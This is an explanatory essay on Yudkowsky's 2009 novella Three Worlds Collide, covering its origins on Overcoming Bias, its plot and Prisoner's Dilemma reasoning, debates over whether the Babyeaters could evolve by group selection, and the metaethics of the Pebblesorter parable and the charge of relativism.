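# Three Worlds Collide and fiction about alien values and metaethics

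## What is Three Worlds Collide and how did it come to be written?

*Three Worlds Collide* (2009) is a science-fiction novella by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human rationality. The crew of a human starship meet two alien species within about a day. The first, whom the crew call the Babyeaters, hold it sacred to eat most of their own children. The second, the Superhappies, have abolished pain among themselves and mean to abolish it everywhere else, including in human space. People spend much of the story around a conference table, trying to decide what they may do to the Babyeaters and what they must accept from the Superhappies.

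Yudkowsky says in his short introduction that he wrote Three Worlds Collide to illustrate "some points on naturalistic metaethics and diverse other issues of rational conduct". Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Whether it is wrong to eat children is a question in ethics, while metaethics covers what kind of fact that wrongness would be and whether any argument could lead a creature that had never felt it to recognize it. A naturalistic answer explains morality without divine commands or moral facts beyond those that science could study.

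The story's main philosophical target is a strong form of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If moral realism holds and the three species really disagree, then at least one of them is mistaken, and somebody could in principle point out the mistake. Early on, an officer hopes the crew might convince the Babyeaters that they are wrong. The Ship's Confessor, who guards the crew's sanity, replies, "I don't believe that's how it works."

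### From the blog to the novella

The story first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog with ties to Oxford University that covered self-deception and errors of judgment. Its two main writers were Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In the summer of 2008 Yudkowsky set out his metaethics there in a long series of posts. From December 2008 to late January 2009 he wrote another series, called Fun Theory, about what would make a future worth living in once the obvious miseries were gone. He then argued in "Value is Fragile" that a future missing even one important part of human values could lose nearly all its worth. His next post, on 30 January 2009, was the first part of the novella.

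So the theory came first, and some of the characters argue for positions that Yudkowsky had already defended in essays. When one reader complained that fiction did not belong on the blog, he answered that LessWrong, the site he was then preparing, was not ready, and that people were asking him what values aliens might have. In the comments under *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the first part of the story, he told a sceptic that he had needed baby-eating aliens, so he "wrote the bottom line first" and fitted an evolutionary history to it afterwards. He added that he believed the point he was using them to make.

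The other seven parts followed at one a day. The last came out on 6 February, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Epilogue*, a later notice on LessWrong. After the fifth part, which leaves the crew facing what looks like a forced surrender, Yudkowsky set readers a puzzle. He said he would post the same remaining instalments whatever they answered, but the second ending would become the "True" one only if somebody suggested the alternative solution. Somebody presumably did, since the contents list of *Three Worlds Collide* gives part six as "Normal Ending: Last Tears" and part seven as "True Ending: Sacrificial Fire". The epilogue, "Atonement", continues the True Ending.

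### A future in which AI never worked

Yudkowsky begins by ruling out the technologies he took most seriously. He calls the setting "an impossible outcome" in which AI and molecular nanotechnology never worked, biotechnology "only sort-of worked", and humanity nonetheless survived and reached the stars. The setting is not his forecast. Only weeks before, he had argued on the same blog that a self-improving AI might quickly outpace the rest of the world, in an exchange that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as a book by Hanson and Yudkowsky. Ruling out AI leaves the decisions to people, since they have no machine wiser than themselves to consult. The AI that never worked was evidently the kind that could think for itself, because the ship's programmer finds an old statistical translation program in the archive, remarks "here goes machine learning", and soon has a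 rough version of an alien message.

Ships in this future travel by starline, a wormhole that appears near a star and leads to another star. More than a billion starlines lead away from the Sun in no predictable pattern, and every world that humans have explored lies beyond the range of Earth's telescopes. Most colonies are a single jump from Earth. Two species could therefore expand for a long time without meeting. Three civilisations meet in the story because of a nova, an outburst on the surface of a dwarf star that has been drawing hydrogen from its companion. The nova sends a surge down all the starlines that leave its system, and each civilisation has a starline to the place and sends a ship to look, which explains why the three ships are there together. If a star is destroyed outright, its starlines vanish with it, which matters later in the story.

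The human ship is the *Impossible Possible World*, from the colony system of Huygens. Its people live for centuries, and the title of Lord or Lady marks a hundred years' practice of a profession. The ship's psychologist loses her title on the first day because she has become humanity's first xenopsychologist, and so a beginner. Lord Akon, an Administrator, chairs the Command Conference. He hears everyone's advice and then decides alone, and he forfeits 120 years of salary held in escrow if he blunders indefensibly. The Lord Pilot argues most loudly for action, first against the Babyeaters and later against the Superhappies.

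The Ship's Confessor wears a hood that hides his face and a device that alters his voice. Only he may carry a stunner, which is for use on anyone who goes insane, and his order forbids him to command. His job is "guarding sanity, not morality", so he will interrupt an officer who demands a crusade without saying what it is for, but he will not tell the officers which goal to choose.

The ship relies heavily on prediction markets for ordinary decisions. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs, so a contract's price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Hanson had promoted such markets for years. In the story they fail when they would be most useful, because the news of aliens makes every price swing so wildly that the officer who interprets the markets reports that he can't interpret them. Akon has to manage without them.

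### The plot

The *Impossible* arrives to find a Babyeater ship already in the system. Neither side fires. They exchange archives, and the humans learn that the Babyeaters eat their own children. Some officers want to attack at once and rescue the young, but Akon refuses to shoot first. The Babyeaters send a carefully composed treatise urging humans to eat their children too.

Then a ship arrives from the Superhappies, a species with far more advanced technology than the humans or the Babyeaters. Most of the ship's crew collapse in distress on learning of the Babyeater children. Its emergency commander, the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu, tells Akon that her species finds human suffering intolerable as well, and later proposes a settlement. The Babyeaters would eat only offspring that are not yet sentient. Humans would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. The Superhappies would acquire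 humour and a taste for human art, and both they and the humans would begin to bear extra infants and eat most of them before sentience. Akon is inclined to accept, since his crew would have to abandon the Babyeater children to use the only escape they have found. The Superhappies destroy the Babyeater ship and leave to deal with that species first.

In the Normal Ending, the transformation of humanity goes ahead, and many people kill themselves before it reaches them. In the True Ending, the Confessor stuns Akon, takes command even though he is forbidden to, and has the crew blow up the star Huygens. This cuts the Superhappies off from Earth and kills about fifteen billion people.

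In *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the first part of Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide*, the children that the Babyeaters eat have full-sized brains in tiny bodies. They can talk, and they protest while the adults eat them. The narrator remarks that "preteens" would have been a more accurate translation than "babies". An abstract on the website of the researcher Pablo Stafforini, labelled as AI-generated, wrongly says that the Babyeaters consume infants "before they reach sentience". That is the remedy the Superhappies propose, and the crew are upset because the children are already sentient when they are eaten.

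### The Prisoner's Dilemma at first contact

Three Worlds Collide uses ideas from decision theory throughout. One is the utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. These preferences need not be selfish. An agent who cares about strangers gives higher numbers to outcomes in which the strangers do well. The Lady 3rd describes her settlement as a plan to "combine and compromise the utility functions of the three species".

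The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom must choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. In the usual telling they are prisoners, and to defect is to betray one's partner for a lighter sentence. At the nova, to cooperate is to hold fire and to defect is to shoot. With some illustrative numbers, the humans' payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

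| | Babyeaters hold fire | Babyeaters fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans hold fire** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans fire** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the Babyeaters hold fire, the humans get 5 by shooting and 3 by holding fire. If the Babyeaters shoot, the humans get 1 by shooting back and 0 by holding fire. Shooting is better for the humans either way, and the same reasoning applies to the Babyeaters. If both sides follow it, they get 1 each, although both could have had 3. The same dilemma arises whenever each player gets the most from one-sided betrayal, less from mutual cooperation, less still from mutual defection, and the least from being the one betrayed.

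Within minutes of contact, the humans must decide whether to trust the aliens. Shields protect the human ship from the nova's radiation, but a beam from the alien ship could disable them. The Lord Pilot wants to raise deflectors against such a beam. Akon notices that the aliens have raised none, takes this for a gesture of goodwill, and orders the deflectors prepared but left off. He thinks any species that can colonise space must understand the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Pilot reasonably objects that the aliens' technology is too weak to stop a human attack, so they lose nothing by leaving their shields down and may tempt the humans to do the same. Akon answers that the aliens could have attacked before anyone knew they were there, but they spoke instead. The Confessor warns him that he is assuming too much about aliens.

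Akon's gamble succeeds, though he probably isn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma yet. At this point the humans would gain only safety by killing the strangers, and most of them would much rather talk. A crew that prefers mutual peace to a successful ambush does best to hold fire whenever it expects the other side to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and the only difficulty is for each side to trust that the other will hold fire.

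The real dilemma arises a day later, once the crew know what happens to the children. Now the Lord Pilot and the Lady Sensory, who runs the ship's sensors, would prefer a successful surprise attack to peace, out of compassion. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] War and/or Peace (2/8)*, reproduces a summary of this part that begins "The true prisoner's dilemma against aliens". The phrase goes back to a post of September 2008, in which Yudkowsky complained that the usual version with prisoners is too easy. Readers feel some loyalty to the partner in the next cell, so the numbers in the table do not reflect what they want. In a true dilemma the numbers already include everything the player cares about, even fairness and pity, and defection still scores higher. Akon says that he never understood the game until that day. He cannot prove that holding fire is the better move, but he asks the Pilot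 whether they want to live in a universe of cooperation or of defection. He also points out that the Babyeaters have had time to work out that humans do not eat their young, and they still have not fired.

Akon reasons the same way when he accepts the Superhappies' terms. They had dealt as fairly as they could, and humanity "could only do the same". In the game's terms, the Confessor's coup in the True Ending is a defection against a partner who had cooperated, and he stuns Akon because Akon would have kept his word.

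### Readers then and since

Yudkowsky's introduction accurately describes the novella as "widely popular and widely criticized". Commenters on the first instalment disputed the aliens' biology in detail, and after the third, one reader declared that the blog had jumped the shark.

The most useful early notice is *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, in which the novelist Peter Watts (2009) recommended the story on his blog while new parts were still appearing. Watts, a Canadian who trained as a marine biologist, had earned a Hugo nomination for *Blindsight*, a first-contact novel with very strange aliens. He likened the novella to a 1950s first-contact tale by a Jonathan Swift with "a background in game theory", a line that Yudkowsky then placed at the head of his introduction. Watts also singled out the aliens' biology for praise. He wrote before either ending was published ("Nothing has blown up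 yet"), so his praise covers the set-up and the comedy but not the destruction of Huygens.

His commenters immediately began debating the philosophy. One defended ideal observer theory, which holds that the right judgment is the one a fully informed and impartial judge would make, and concluded that the Babyeaters were "simply wrong". Someone replied that it is very dangerous to treat one's own cultural baseline as a universal standard. Another commenter doubted that the crew could know what the eaten children felt, because their translation program had only just begun to work. A different reader complained that the story loses the best part of its dilemma once the Superhappies arrive and undertake to deal with the Babyeaters themselves, because humans no longer have to choose between interfering and looking away.

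People still read the story on LessWrong, which now hosts it. MinibearRex led a rereading of Yudkowsky's old posts there and reached the novella in February 2013. Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue with close ties to the site, runs a weekly group that reads the same posts over dinner, and the announcement of its fifty-first meeting, on 30 September 2025, links to the first part. In May 2026, a commenter mentioned the novella under a short story about a wave of pure pleasure that overruns the world. These examples all come from one community, so they are little evidence of how many people outside it have read the story.

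## Could a species evolve to hold eating its children sacred?

Babyeater parents love their children, and they regard overcoming that love as the noblest thing a parent can do. In *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the ship's Xenopsychologist tells the officers how such creatures might have evolved, after only one day with the aliens' archive. Her brief account is more biologically careful than the plot requires, but one of Yudkowsky's readers found a weak point in it within a day.

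### From crystal farming to a sacred duty

The Babyeaters' ancestors produced hundreds of offspring in a spawning season, a pattern biologists call r-strategy reproduction. When they were about as intelligent as chimpanzees, they began to farm crystals for food. Adults formed tribes to guard their territory and kept the young together in a pen to feed them, but they could not grow enough crystal for all the children.

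Parents who put more children into the common pen were likely to have more of their own survive, so no parent could gain by having fewer. But the adults culled the young in the pen because the tribe as a whole raised more survivors when those remaining got more food and attention. Some parents tried to hide a child or go easy on their own children, and the tribe treated them as human tribes treat traitors. That threat removed the advantage of mercy, and the species began to shift towards a K-strategy.

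As their societies grew more complex, the Babyeaters acquired honour, friendship and concern for the good of the tribe, much as humans did. These feelings developed from the emotions that had first enforced the cull, so a Babyeater's admiration for a friend's honesty is an extension of its approval of a parent who takes part in the cull. The Babyeater word for good literally means "to eat children".

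By the time the humans arrive, the practice has long since stopped being useful. A parent may spawn a hundred children, of whom one survives. The Babyeaters have the technology to change their bodies so that each birth yields a single child, but they have chosen not to. As one commenter on the first part explained, this is consistent because the old benefit to the tribe accounts for their having the value but plays no part in their moral reasoning. Similarly, natural selection explains why human parents love their children, but they would not stop if somebody showed them that it no longer spread their genes.

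The deaths are also worse than the first part suggests, because in part two the children die slowly in their parents' stomachs. When a commenter on the first part spoke rather leniently of the Babyeaters, Yudkowsky reminded him of this.

### A people without forgiveness

Since the Babyeaters' first great rule was against sparing anyone, they never developed a concept of forgiveness. They write "wrong" with the same symbol as "mercy". They can imagine only discreditable or calculating reasons for going easy on an offender: he is an ally, he would make a useful puppet, or the avenger is too lazy or cowardly to act. They also punish those who fail to punish. The Xenopsychologist suspects that this explains their baffling first message. The humans had not opened fire, and the Babyeaters, who assume that any decent creature eats its young, inferred that the humans did too.

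The Xenopsychologist says that even if someone did persuade the Babyeaters that eating their children was a terrible wrong, they would hunt themselves down until none was left.

A reader asked how a species could survive without forgiveness, which helps humans end feuds. Another answered that a feud can continue only if someone survives. For most of Babyeater history, every war was a war of extermination, so nobody was left to take revenge. An idea from science, the "reasonable mistake", eventually ended the wars. A Babyeater who reasons properly from too little data may reach a false conclusion without being inherently flawed, so others need not kill him. If a large group all went wrong together, this was the most likely explanation. Many Babyeaters at first found the idea immoral, and in their last war the users of science killed everyone who rejected it. Since then the Babyeaters have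 been at peace and have executed only individual heretics.

The Babyeaters are therefore better than humans at something humans care about a great deal, though they became so in a way no human would choose, and it is doubtful whether their tolerance covers outsiders. In most of their science fiction, the aliens also eat their children. In the few stories where the aliens don't, they are monsters whom the heroes must exterminate.

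### Why biologists doubt selection for the good of the group

The Xenopsychologist's explanation depends on group selection, the idea that a trait can spread because groups that have it outlast or outbreed groups that lack it, even if it harms the individuals who carry it. Darwin used the idea to explain human morality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection*, he argued that a tribe with many brave and faithful members would conquer other tribes, though he admitted that the bravest would often die childless. The Xenopsychologist applies the same reasoning to the Babyeaters, with eating children as the virtue instead of bravery and faithfulness.

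Most biologists came to distrust such explanations in the 1960s. One target was Vero Wynne-Edwards's claim that animals limit their own breeding so as not to exhaust their food. *Levels of Selection* (Sinervo 1997) gives the standard reply. An individual that ignores the limit leaves more offspring than its restrained neighbours, and its descendants take over the group. Groups also die out and replace one another far more slowly than individuals do, so unrestrained breeders have usually taken over before competition between groups can eliminate them. Migration weakens group selection further, as lecture notes from the University of Utah explain, because it evens out the differences between groups that selection would act on.

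Yudkowsky knew all this, and had taught it to the same readers. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, gives the condition under which a self-sacrificing trait can spread:

C / B < F

Here C is what an individual loses by making the sacrifice, and B is what its neighbours gain. F, which biologists write with the subscript ST, is the average relatedness between an individual and the neighbours who benefit. Suppose a parent gives up one surviving child, and its neighbours together raise four more as a result. C/B is then one quarter. Such restraint can spread among full siblings, whose relatedness is one half, but not among unrelated members of a tribe, for whom F is close to zero.

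He also quotes a simulation in which altruism survived only under narrow conditions. Altruism reduced an individual's fitness by 3%, all-altruist groups did twice as well as all-selfish ones, and each group had 25 members. Migrants from other groups replaced a fifth of those who died. Under these favorable assumptions, altruists and selfish individuals ended up coexisting. When the groups had 50 members, or when altruism reduced fitness by 6%, selfishness took over completely.

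If the tribe kills a merciful parent's whole line, that parent loses more by mercy than they gain, so culling is in each individual's interest. Individuals would rather leave the punishing to others, which is why it matters that the Babyeaters also punish non-punishers. The Xenopsychologist names enforcement as the exception to the rule about non-relatives, and in his 2007 post Yudkowsky had likewise allowed that it changes "the game entirely". Where everyone punishes deviation, each individual does best to comply, whether the custom is to share food or to eat children. Enforcement can therefore explain why a terrible custom lasts, but not why tribes would settle on it rather than one that served them better.

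### Wade's beetles

When commenters questioned his aliens, Yudkowsky cited a laboratory experiment in which, he said, group selection had produced cannibalism. In the 1970s, the biologist Michael Wade kept flour beetles in many separate populations. In one set, he started each new round from the groups with the most beetles, and in another, from the groups with the fewest. For comparison, he also kept populations in which he chose the groups at random or let selection act only on individuals. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds, the groups selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20.

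Yudkowsky's 2007 post turns this into a parable. According to Yudkowsky, the adult beetles in the small groups had adapted to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", where a romantic would expect them to have learned restraint.

The evidence for that sentence is mixed. Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), an essay that connects the beetles with the Babyeaters, says he cannot see the result in the paper that Yudkowsky cites. Goldsby and colleagues say that cannibalism was higher under selection for small groups. Wade's own 1976 paper partly explains the discrepancy. He found that in some of the small populations the beetles ate more of the young than in the comparison groups, while in others they developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs. An average over all these populations therefore obscures the increase in cannibalism. Slower breeding, the outcome the romantics hoped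 for, was also among the results. The detail about female larvae seems to have no support in Wade's paper.

Wade's small groups are also the wrong comparison for the Babyeaters. Babyeater tribes fight wars of extermination, which a tribe with more adults presumably tends to win, so they correspond to the beetles that Wade selected for large groups. Cannibalism went down in those beetles, according to Goldsby and colleagues. The experiment supports the general warning in Yudkowsky's post that selection between groups need not produce anything a human would find beautiful, but it gives little reason to expect a species like the Babyeaters.

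Laboratory experiments give the story more support on whether group selection can work at all. *Multilevel selection* (Goodnight 2005) lists twelve studies on beetles, plants, hens and other organisms, and every one found a significant response to group selection, usually larger than the classic models would predict. This is partly because Wade founded each new group from a single parent group, so differences between groups could build up over the generations, whereas the early models mixed individuals from all the groups each generation. Groups can also differ in how their members affect one another, and selection on individuals cannot easily act on those differences.

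In ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson, a leading defender of group selection, describes two ways William Muir bred caged hens to lay more eggs. When Muir bred from the best layer in each cage, production fell, because the best layers bullied their cage-mates and stopped them from laying. When he bred from all the hens in the best cages, production rose by 160% in six generations.

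The experimental results are mixed. *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* reports no response after six rounds of selecting groups for large or small populations. In all of these experiments, a scientist also decides which groups will breed, with a regularity that is hard to find in the wild. Wilson replies that groups in the laboratory form much as they might in nature, and complains that the experiments have hardly changed his colleagues' minds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of science now accept selection at several levels, while most evolutionary biologists still prefer to reason about genes.

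Among the Babyeaters, war selects between groups, as the experimenter did. Yudkowsky added in the comments that the species does not have two sexes as humans do, so a victorious tribe wipes out the losers entirely, where human victors might kill only the men. With frequent wars of this kind and chimpanzee-level memories for who did what, group selection is at least a respectable premise.

### Carl's objection

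The most persistent critic in the thread was a commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Carl. He was willing to grant group selection, but argued that, given everything the Xenopsychologist says, it would have got rid of the cull.

He began with the pen, asking why parents would not simply feed their own young. The story implies that they can recognise them, since some parents try to spare their own during the cull. Treating one's own offspring differently is one of the most common adaptations on Earth, and it is much simpler than a tribe-wide system of punishment. A farmer as clever as a chimpanzee could surely manage it, since even salamander larvae treat kin differently. In an experiment that Sinervo describes, David Pfennig reared cannibalistic tiger salamander larvae in tubs and found that they ate unrelated larvae most often, half-siblings less, and full siblings least.

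Yudkowsky answered that evolution fails to do many things that look like good ideas, and that he was assuming some economy of scale in tending children together. He also cited ants, which police one another's breeding although they are not clones. Other commenters pointed out that sister ants, unlike members of a Babyeater tribe, are unusually close relatives and so have little reason to compete.

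Carl then accepted the shared pen but argued that the cull would not survive in it. Food placed in the pen feeds everybody's children, so a parent who farms mostly feeds other parents' young, while a parent who breeds adds only its own. Selection within the tribe therefore favours breeding as much as possible and farming as little as possible, and a tribe that evolves this way starves. The tribes that last will punish members who bring too little food, but enforced farming leaves those members less effort for producing children whom nobody can feed.

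He gave the example of a tribe whose members spend 90% of their effort on reproduction and 10% on food. They produce 5,000 offspring and eat all but 30, the most the food will support. Then a gene appears that disposes its carriers to punish anyone who neglects the farm. Effort moves from breeding to food, more children live, and the tribe outgrows and exterminates its neighbours.

Carl did not calculate the size of the advantage, but his figures imply that, if breeding and farming both give returns in proportion to effort, a tribe could put about 5% of its effort into breeding and 95% into food, produce some 285 children, and raise them all. That is more than nine times the original number of survivors, so such a tribe would soon outcompete a neighbouring one that ate its surplus children.

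Yudkowsky's best reply disputed the 90% figure. He said he was assuming that infants need very few resources and that a child consumes nearly all of its resources later, when it grows fast. The Babyeaters eat their young just before this growth but after they have become sentient. The reply is stronger than it looks. Suppose that breeding takes 10% of the tribe's effort and feeding takes 90%, and that the tribe produces 3,000 children and raises 30, close to the story's one in a hundred. If the tribe stopped producing surplus children entirely, it would still raise only about 33. An advantage of that size might well take a very long time to overturn an entrenched and violently defended custom.

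The dispute therefore depends on how many resources a Babyeater child has used by the age at which its parents eat it. In any animal we know, raising young until they could talk would take a lot of resources. Yudkowsky had stipulated that Babyeater brains are small and need few resources, and another reader asked why the adults had not grown bigger ones and become far cleverer than humans. Yudkowsky suggested that the crystal brain might stop working properly above a certain size. Carl thought that the children in the alien recordings looked too large to need so few resources. He also wondered why a species with such efficient brains had not evolved into dwarfs, since 500 small tool-users would easily defeat one big one.

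They also disagreed about how the better rule could get started. Yudkowsky thought that a lone mutant who began condemning idle farmers would become an outcast. Carl replied that one or two determined punishers can make a whole group comply by threatening people, and that the custom of eating children must itself have begun this way, with a few individuals. That last point seems to me hard to answer, because whatever prevents the farming rule from getting started should also have prevented the culling rule.

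A contributor to TV Tropes' *Headscratchers / Three Worlds Collide*, a page of puzzles about the plot, doubts that parents with such large broods would feel the loss of any one child as a sacrifice. The Xenopsychologist partly answers this when she says that parents gave more to each survivor as the species changed, since their love could have grown along with the care. A harder problem, raised on the same page, is that if adults chase children around a pen and catch the slow ones, selection should favour children who trip each other up. That pressure should be strong, because ninety-nine in a hundred die at that stage. Nobody in the story explains how adults with such a childhood became so loyal to their tribes.

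### What depends on the biology

Yudkowsky had written his "bottom line first", and he conceded to his critics that past a certain depth the only true explanation of the Babyeaters is that their author wanted them. At that point he recommended the MST3K Mantra, the advice in a television comedy's theme song to relax because it is just a show. But he thought it would have been cheating to describe something that could not evolve, and he did not think he had done so. Carl, arguing from the other side, reached much the same verdict. He saw no contradiction in the Babyeaters, only "a probabilistic surprise". He withdrew his stronger claim that no children at all would be eaten, but still held that adults would not routinely eat the great majority.

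They still disagreed about whether improbability matters. Carl thought that it depends on the reader. For someone who already accepts that evolution can produce an abhorrent morality, the details of the example are unimportant. But an optimistic science-fiction fan who expects advanced aliens to be kind has to be convinced, and a very unlikely species will not do that. For that purpose Carl wanted an example that took some common pattern from life on Earth a little further. He himself guessed that a large share of evolved civilisations would have moralities at least as bad as the Babyeaters', and he was irritated that Yudkowsky had picked a dubious example when likelier and nastier ones were available.

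Yudkowsky twice asked him to name one. He also explained why nastier aliens would not have been better. If the Babyeaters were orcs, the crew would simply fight them, and the aliens had to be good enough to make the reader hesitate. That is a sound reason for a novelist to give them honour, science and a long peace, but it does not answer the complaint about probability.

Carl is right about warnings, but much of the story's philosophy survives his objection because it requires only that such a mind be possible. When the Lady Sensory wonders whether the crew could talk the Babyeaters out of eating their children, the answer depends on how an argument could affect a creature with those values. That answer would be the same even if no such species had ever existed. The story gives no evidence either way about whether evolved minds tend to come to share a morality, because its author designed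 the Babyeaters to disagree.

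## Do the three species disagree about what is right, or do they mean different things?

In the fourth part of the story, Akon privately asks the Ship's Confessor whether humanity went down the wrong path. The Confessor answers that neither alien species is evidence that it did. He says the Babyeaters try to do the baby-eating thing and the Superhappies do the Super Happy thing, and "they are not asking the same question we are", whatever alien word the translator links to "should".

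Akon says he studied metaethics at sixteen so that he would never let God or some basic moral fact of the universe override his own scruples. It doesn't help him much; he keeps thinking of a ten-year-old with a broken finger and wondering why human doctors only partly numb the pain.

### "Right" as a fixed standard

The theory comes from Yudkowsky's posts of summer 2008. *The Meaning of Right* (Yudkowsky, 2008) introduces it with a simple planning machine built only to save children's lives. The machine searches forward from the actions open to it and backward from situations in which the child lives, labelling every step that leads there. When the two searches meet, it has a plan. The programmer could give the label any name, but it would still stand for the definite property of leading to a child's survival.

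Yudkowsky thinks that the human "should" works in the same way, but with a far longer standard behind it. That standard includes whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and control their own lives, and whether justice has been done. Nobody can write out the whole list. It also includes whatever arguments would change a person's mind if they heard them, so someone's present moral opinions are only estimates of what their standard implies.

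He compares rightness to a remainder in arithmetic. If a creature's brain automatically tagged every group of objects with its remainder after division by five, 17 pebbles and 2 pebbles would seem to it to share a quality. It is true that 17 has this quality and 18 doesn't, even though the quality isn't an extra physical ingredient of the pebbles.

Yudkowsky thinks "right" refers to the human standard, no matter who is acting or speaking. If R(m, x) is the question of whether an act x meets the standard of a mind m, then in his view "right" means R(human, x). If somebody slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, he says, killing would still not be right. He might do it, but only because something other than morality had taken control of him.

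Let x be the eating of the Babyeater children. R(human, x) is no and R(Babyeater, x) is yes. These answers don't contradict each other, just as "17 is odd" doesn't contradict "17 is less than 20". A Babyeater with all the facts could work out R(human, x) as well as any human could. It would agree that eating children is not right in the human sense, but it would keep eating them, because the human sense of "right" isn't what motivates it.

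### The pebble-sorters

Yudkowsky gave the idea its best-known form in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, a parable he posted in August 2008. The Pebblesorters care only about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones, but they can't explain what makes a heap correct. Early Pebblesorters built heaps of 23 or 29. Then the Great Leader Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more. Over the following centuries, educated opinion turned against heaps of 91, and the Pebblesorters scattered them all. Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957, which ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

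The correct heaps contain a prime number of pebbles, one that no smaller whole number except 1 divides evenly. Yudkowsky never mentions this in the parable, and one early commenter admitted missing it. Biko was wrong because 91 is 7 × 13. The philosopher's display of two heaps ended the war because 103 × 19 is 1957, which means the disputed heap is not prime. The Pebblesorters find this convincing without knowing any number theory. A human who saw the same display might learn some arithmetic, but would feel no need to scatter the pebbles.

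Some cynical Pebblesorters, the Heap Relativists, maintain that opinion about heaps has merely drifted over time, with 91 coming into fashion and later going out. They are wrong, since 91 was never prime and giving it up was progress. But they have a point when they warn that an artificial mind might decide to build heaps of 8. Most Pebblesorters find this absurd because they think any powerful intelligence would see at a glance that 8 is incorrect. It would see that 8 is not prime, but that doesn't mean it would care about primes.

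Yudkowsky thinks of human morality in much the same way. There are facts about it that whole civilisations can get wrong, and good arguments can correct their mistakes. But a mind that runs on some other standard could learn all these facts and remain indifferent. A few days later he began marking the Pebblesorters' words with a "p". They p-should split a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19, and humans can agree that this is p-right and still see no reason to do it.

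The analogy makes the human standard look more precise than it may be. Primality has a precise definition that any reader can check, but nobody has such a definition for the human standard. A later critic on LessWrong pointed out that a typical person's values, fully worked out, might not form a coherent whole. On Yudkowsky's theory, "right" would then refer to nothing, though people would presumably still mean something by it.

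### What follows if no argument persuades everyone

Early in the story, the Confessor tells an officer that persuading the Babyeaters isn't how it works. His reply relies on another of the 2008 posts, *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. The post argues that a mind is a physical system and that accepting an argument is an event inside it. If one system responds to an argument by setting some transistor to +3 volts, an engineer could build a nearly identical system that sets it to −3. So for any argument, some possible mind would not accept it. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them.

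This is true, but it damages moral realism less than it may seem to. Yudkowsky himself applies the point to reasoning about evidence. Suppose that four red balls and one white ball come out of a barrel. A mind that follows Laplace's rule, which adds one to the count of each colour, puts the chance that the next ball is red at (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7. Another mind can start from different assumptions, update on the evidence just as consistently, and arrive at 2/7. Perhaps no argument will change its estimate, but there is still a fact about what is in the barrel.

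*No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, a LessWrong post from 2013, makes this point against people who had begun to use the slogan as a decisive refutation of moral realism. If the existence of minds that no argument can persuade doesn't make arithmetic arbitrary, it doesn't make morality arbitrary either. A realist may therefore say that the Babyeaters, like the mind that answers 2/7, are mistaken even though no argument would persuade them.

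Yudkowsky needs a further premise to rule this out, and he supplies one in *The Meaning of Right*. He thinks that evolution explains where human morality came from, and that we have no reason to suspect a source outside humanity. He adds that even if a great light in the sky announced that pain was good and people should kill babies, it would still be up to them whether to obey. Realists would reply that the badness of the children's pain, unlike a command from the sky, is itself a reason for anyone to stop it, and that explaining how humans came to notice this reason doesn't show that it isn't there.

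### Realist, relativist or neither?

Readers have attributed almost every metaethical position to Yudkowsky. *Varieties of Objectivity* (Kantymir 2016), a doctoral thesis on whether morality can be objective, sets out several of the standard ones. Realists such as Russ Shafer-Landau hold that no one's endorsement, actual or hypothetical, makes a moral standard true. Error theorists follow John Mackie, who argued that ordinary moral talk assumes facts too strange to exist, so everyone who engages in it is massively mistaken. Relativists think that moral claims are true only relative to a culture or a person. The table applies these views to the story, assuming that the realist's standard condemns the Babyeaters.

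| | A human: "Eating the children is wrong" | A Babyeater: "Eating the children is right" | Would murder become right if a pill made everyone approve of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Realism** | True | False | No |
| **Error theory** | Untrue | Untrue | No, because nothing is right |
| **Simple relativism** | True by human standards | True by Babyeater standards | Yes, by the new standards |
| **Yudkowsky** | True | True, but the alien word doesn't mean "right" | No |

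Yudkowsky agrees with the realist about the human's claim and the pill, but he is much closer to the relativist about the Babyeater's claim. How readers judge him tends to depend on which of these answers they consider more important.

Yudkowsky rejected the charge of relativism. He believes that humans are better than Pebblesorters because humans care about sentient lives, and he insists that he means by "better" what everybody else means. Pebblesorters, in his terms, are only "p-better", or better by the pebble standard. One commenter replied that this is still relativism, because his whole case stays the same if you swap each human word for its pebble counterpart. The cases are symmetrical, but Yudkowsky answers that the symmetry could matter only from a neutral point between the two species, which nobody occupies. A human who asks which side to take, he says, is already asking a human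 question.

The pill doesn't settle the matter either. A careful relativist can judge the world after the pill by the standards people hold now, and will also conclude that murder there is wrong. The philosopher Richard Chappell, who had criticised the posts as they came out, later explained the remaining difference. On his reading, "right" is a rigid designator, a term that picks out the same thing in every possible situation, as a proper name does. But what it picks out depends on the speaker's own values, suitably idealised. Somebody whose values were fundamentally a killer's would therefore speak a slightly different language, in which "murder is right" was true. Chappell thought this an improvement on simple subjectivism, but he thought the old worries remained, and now concerned why the word means what it does rather than what it means.

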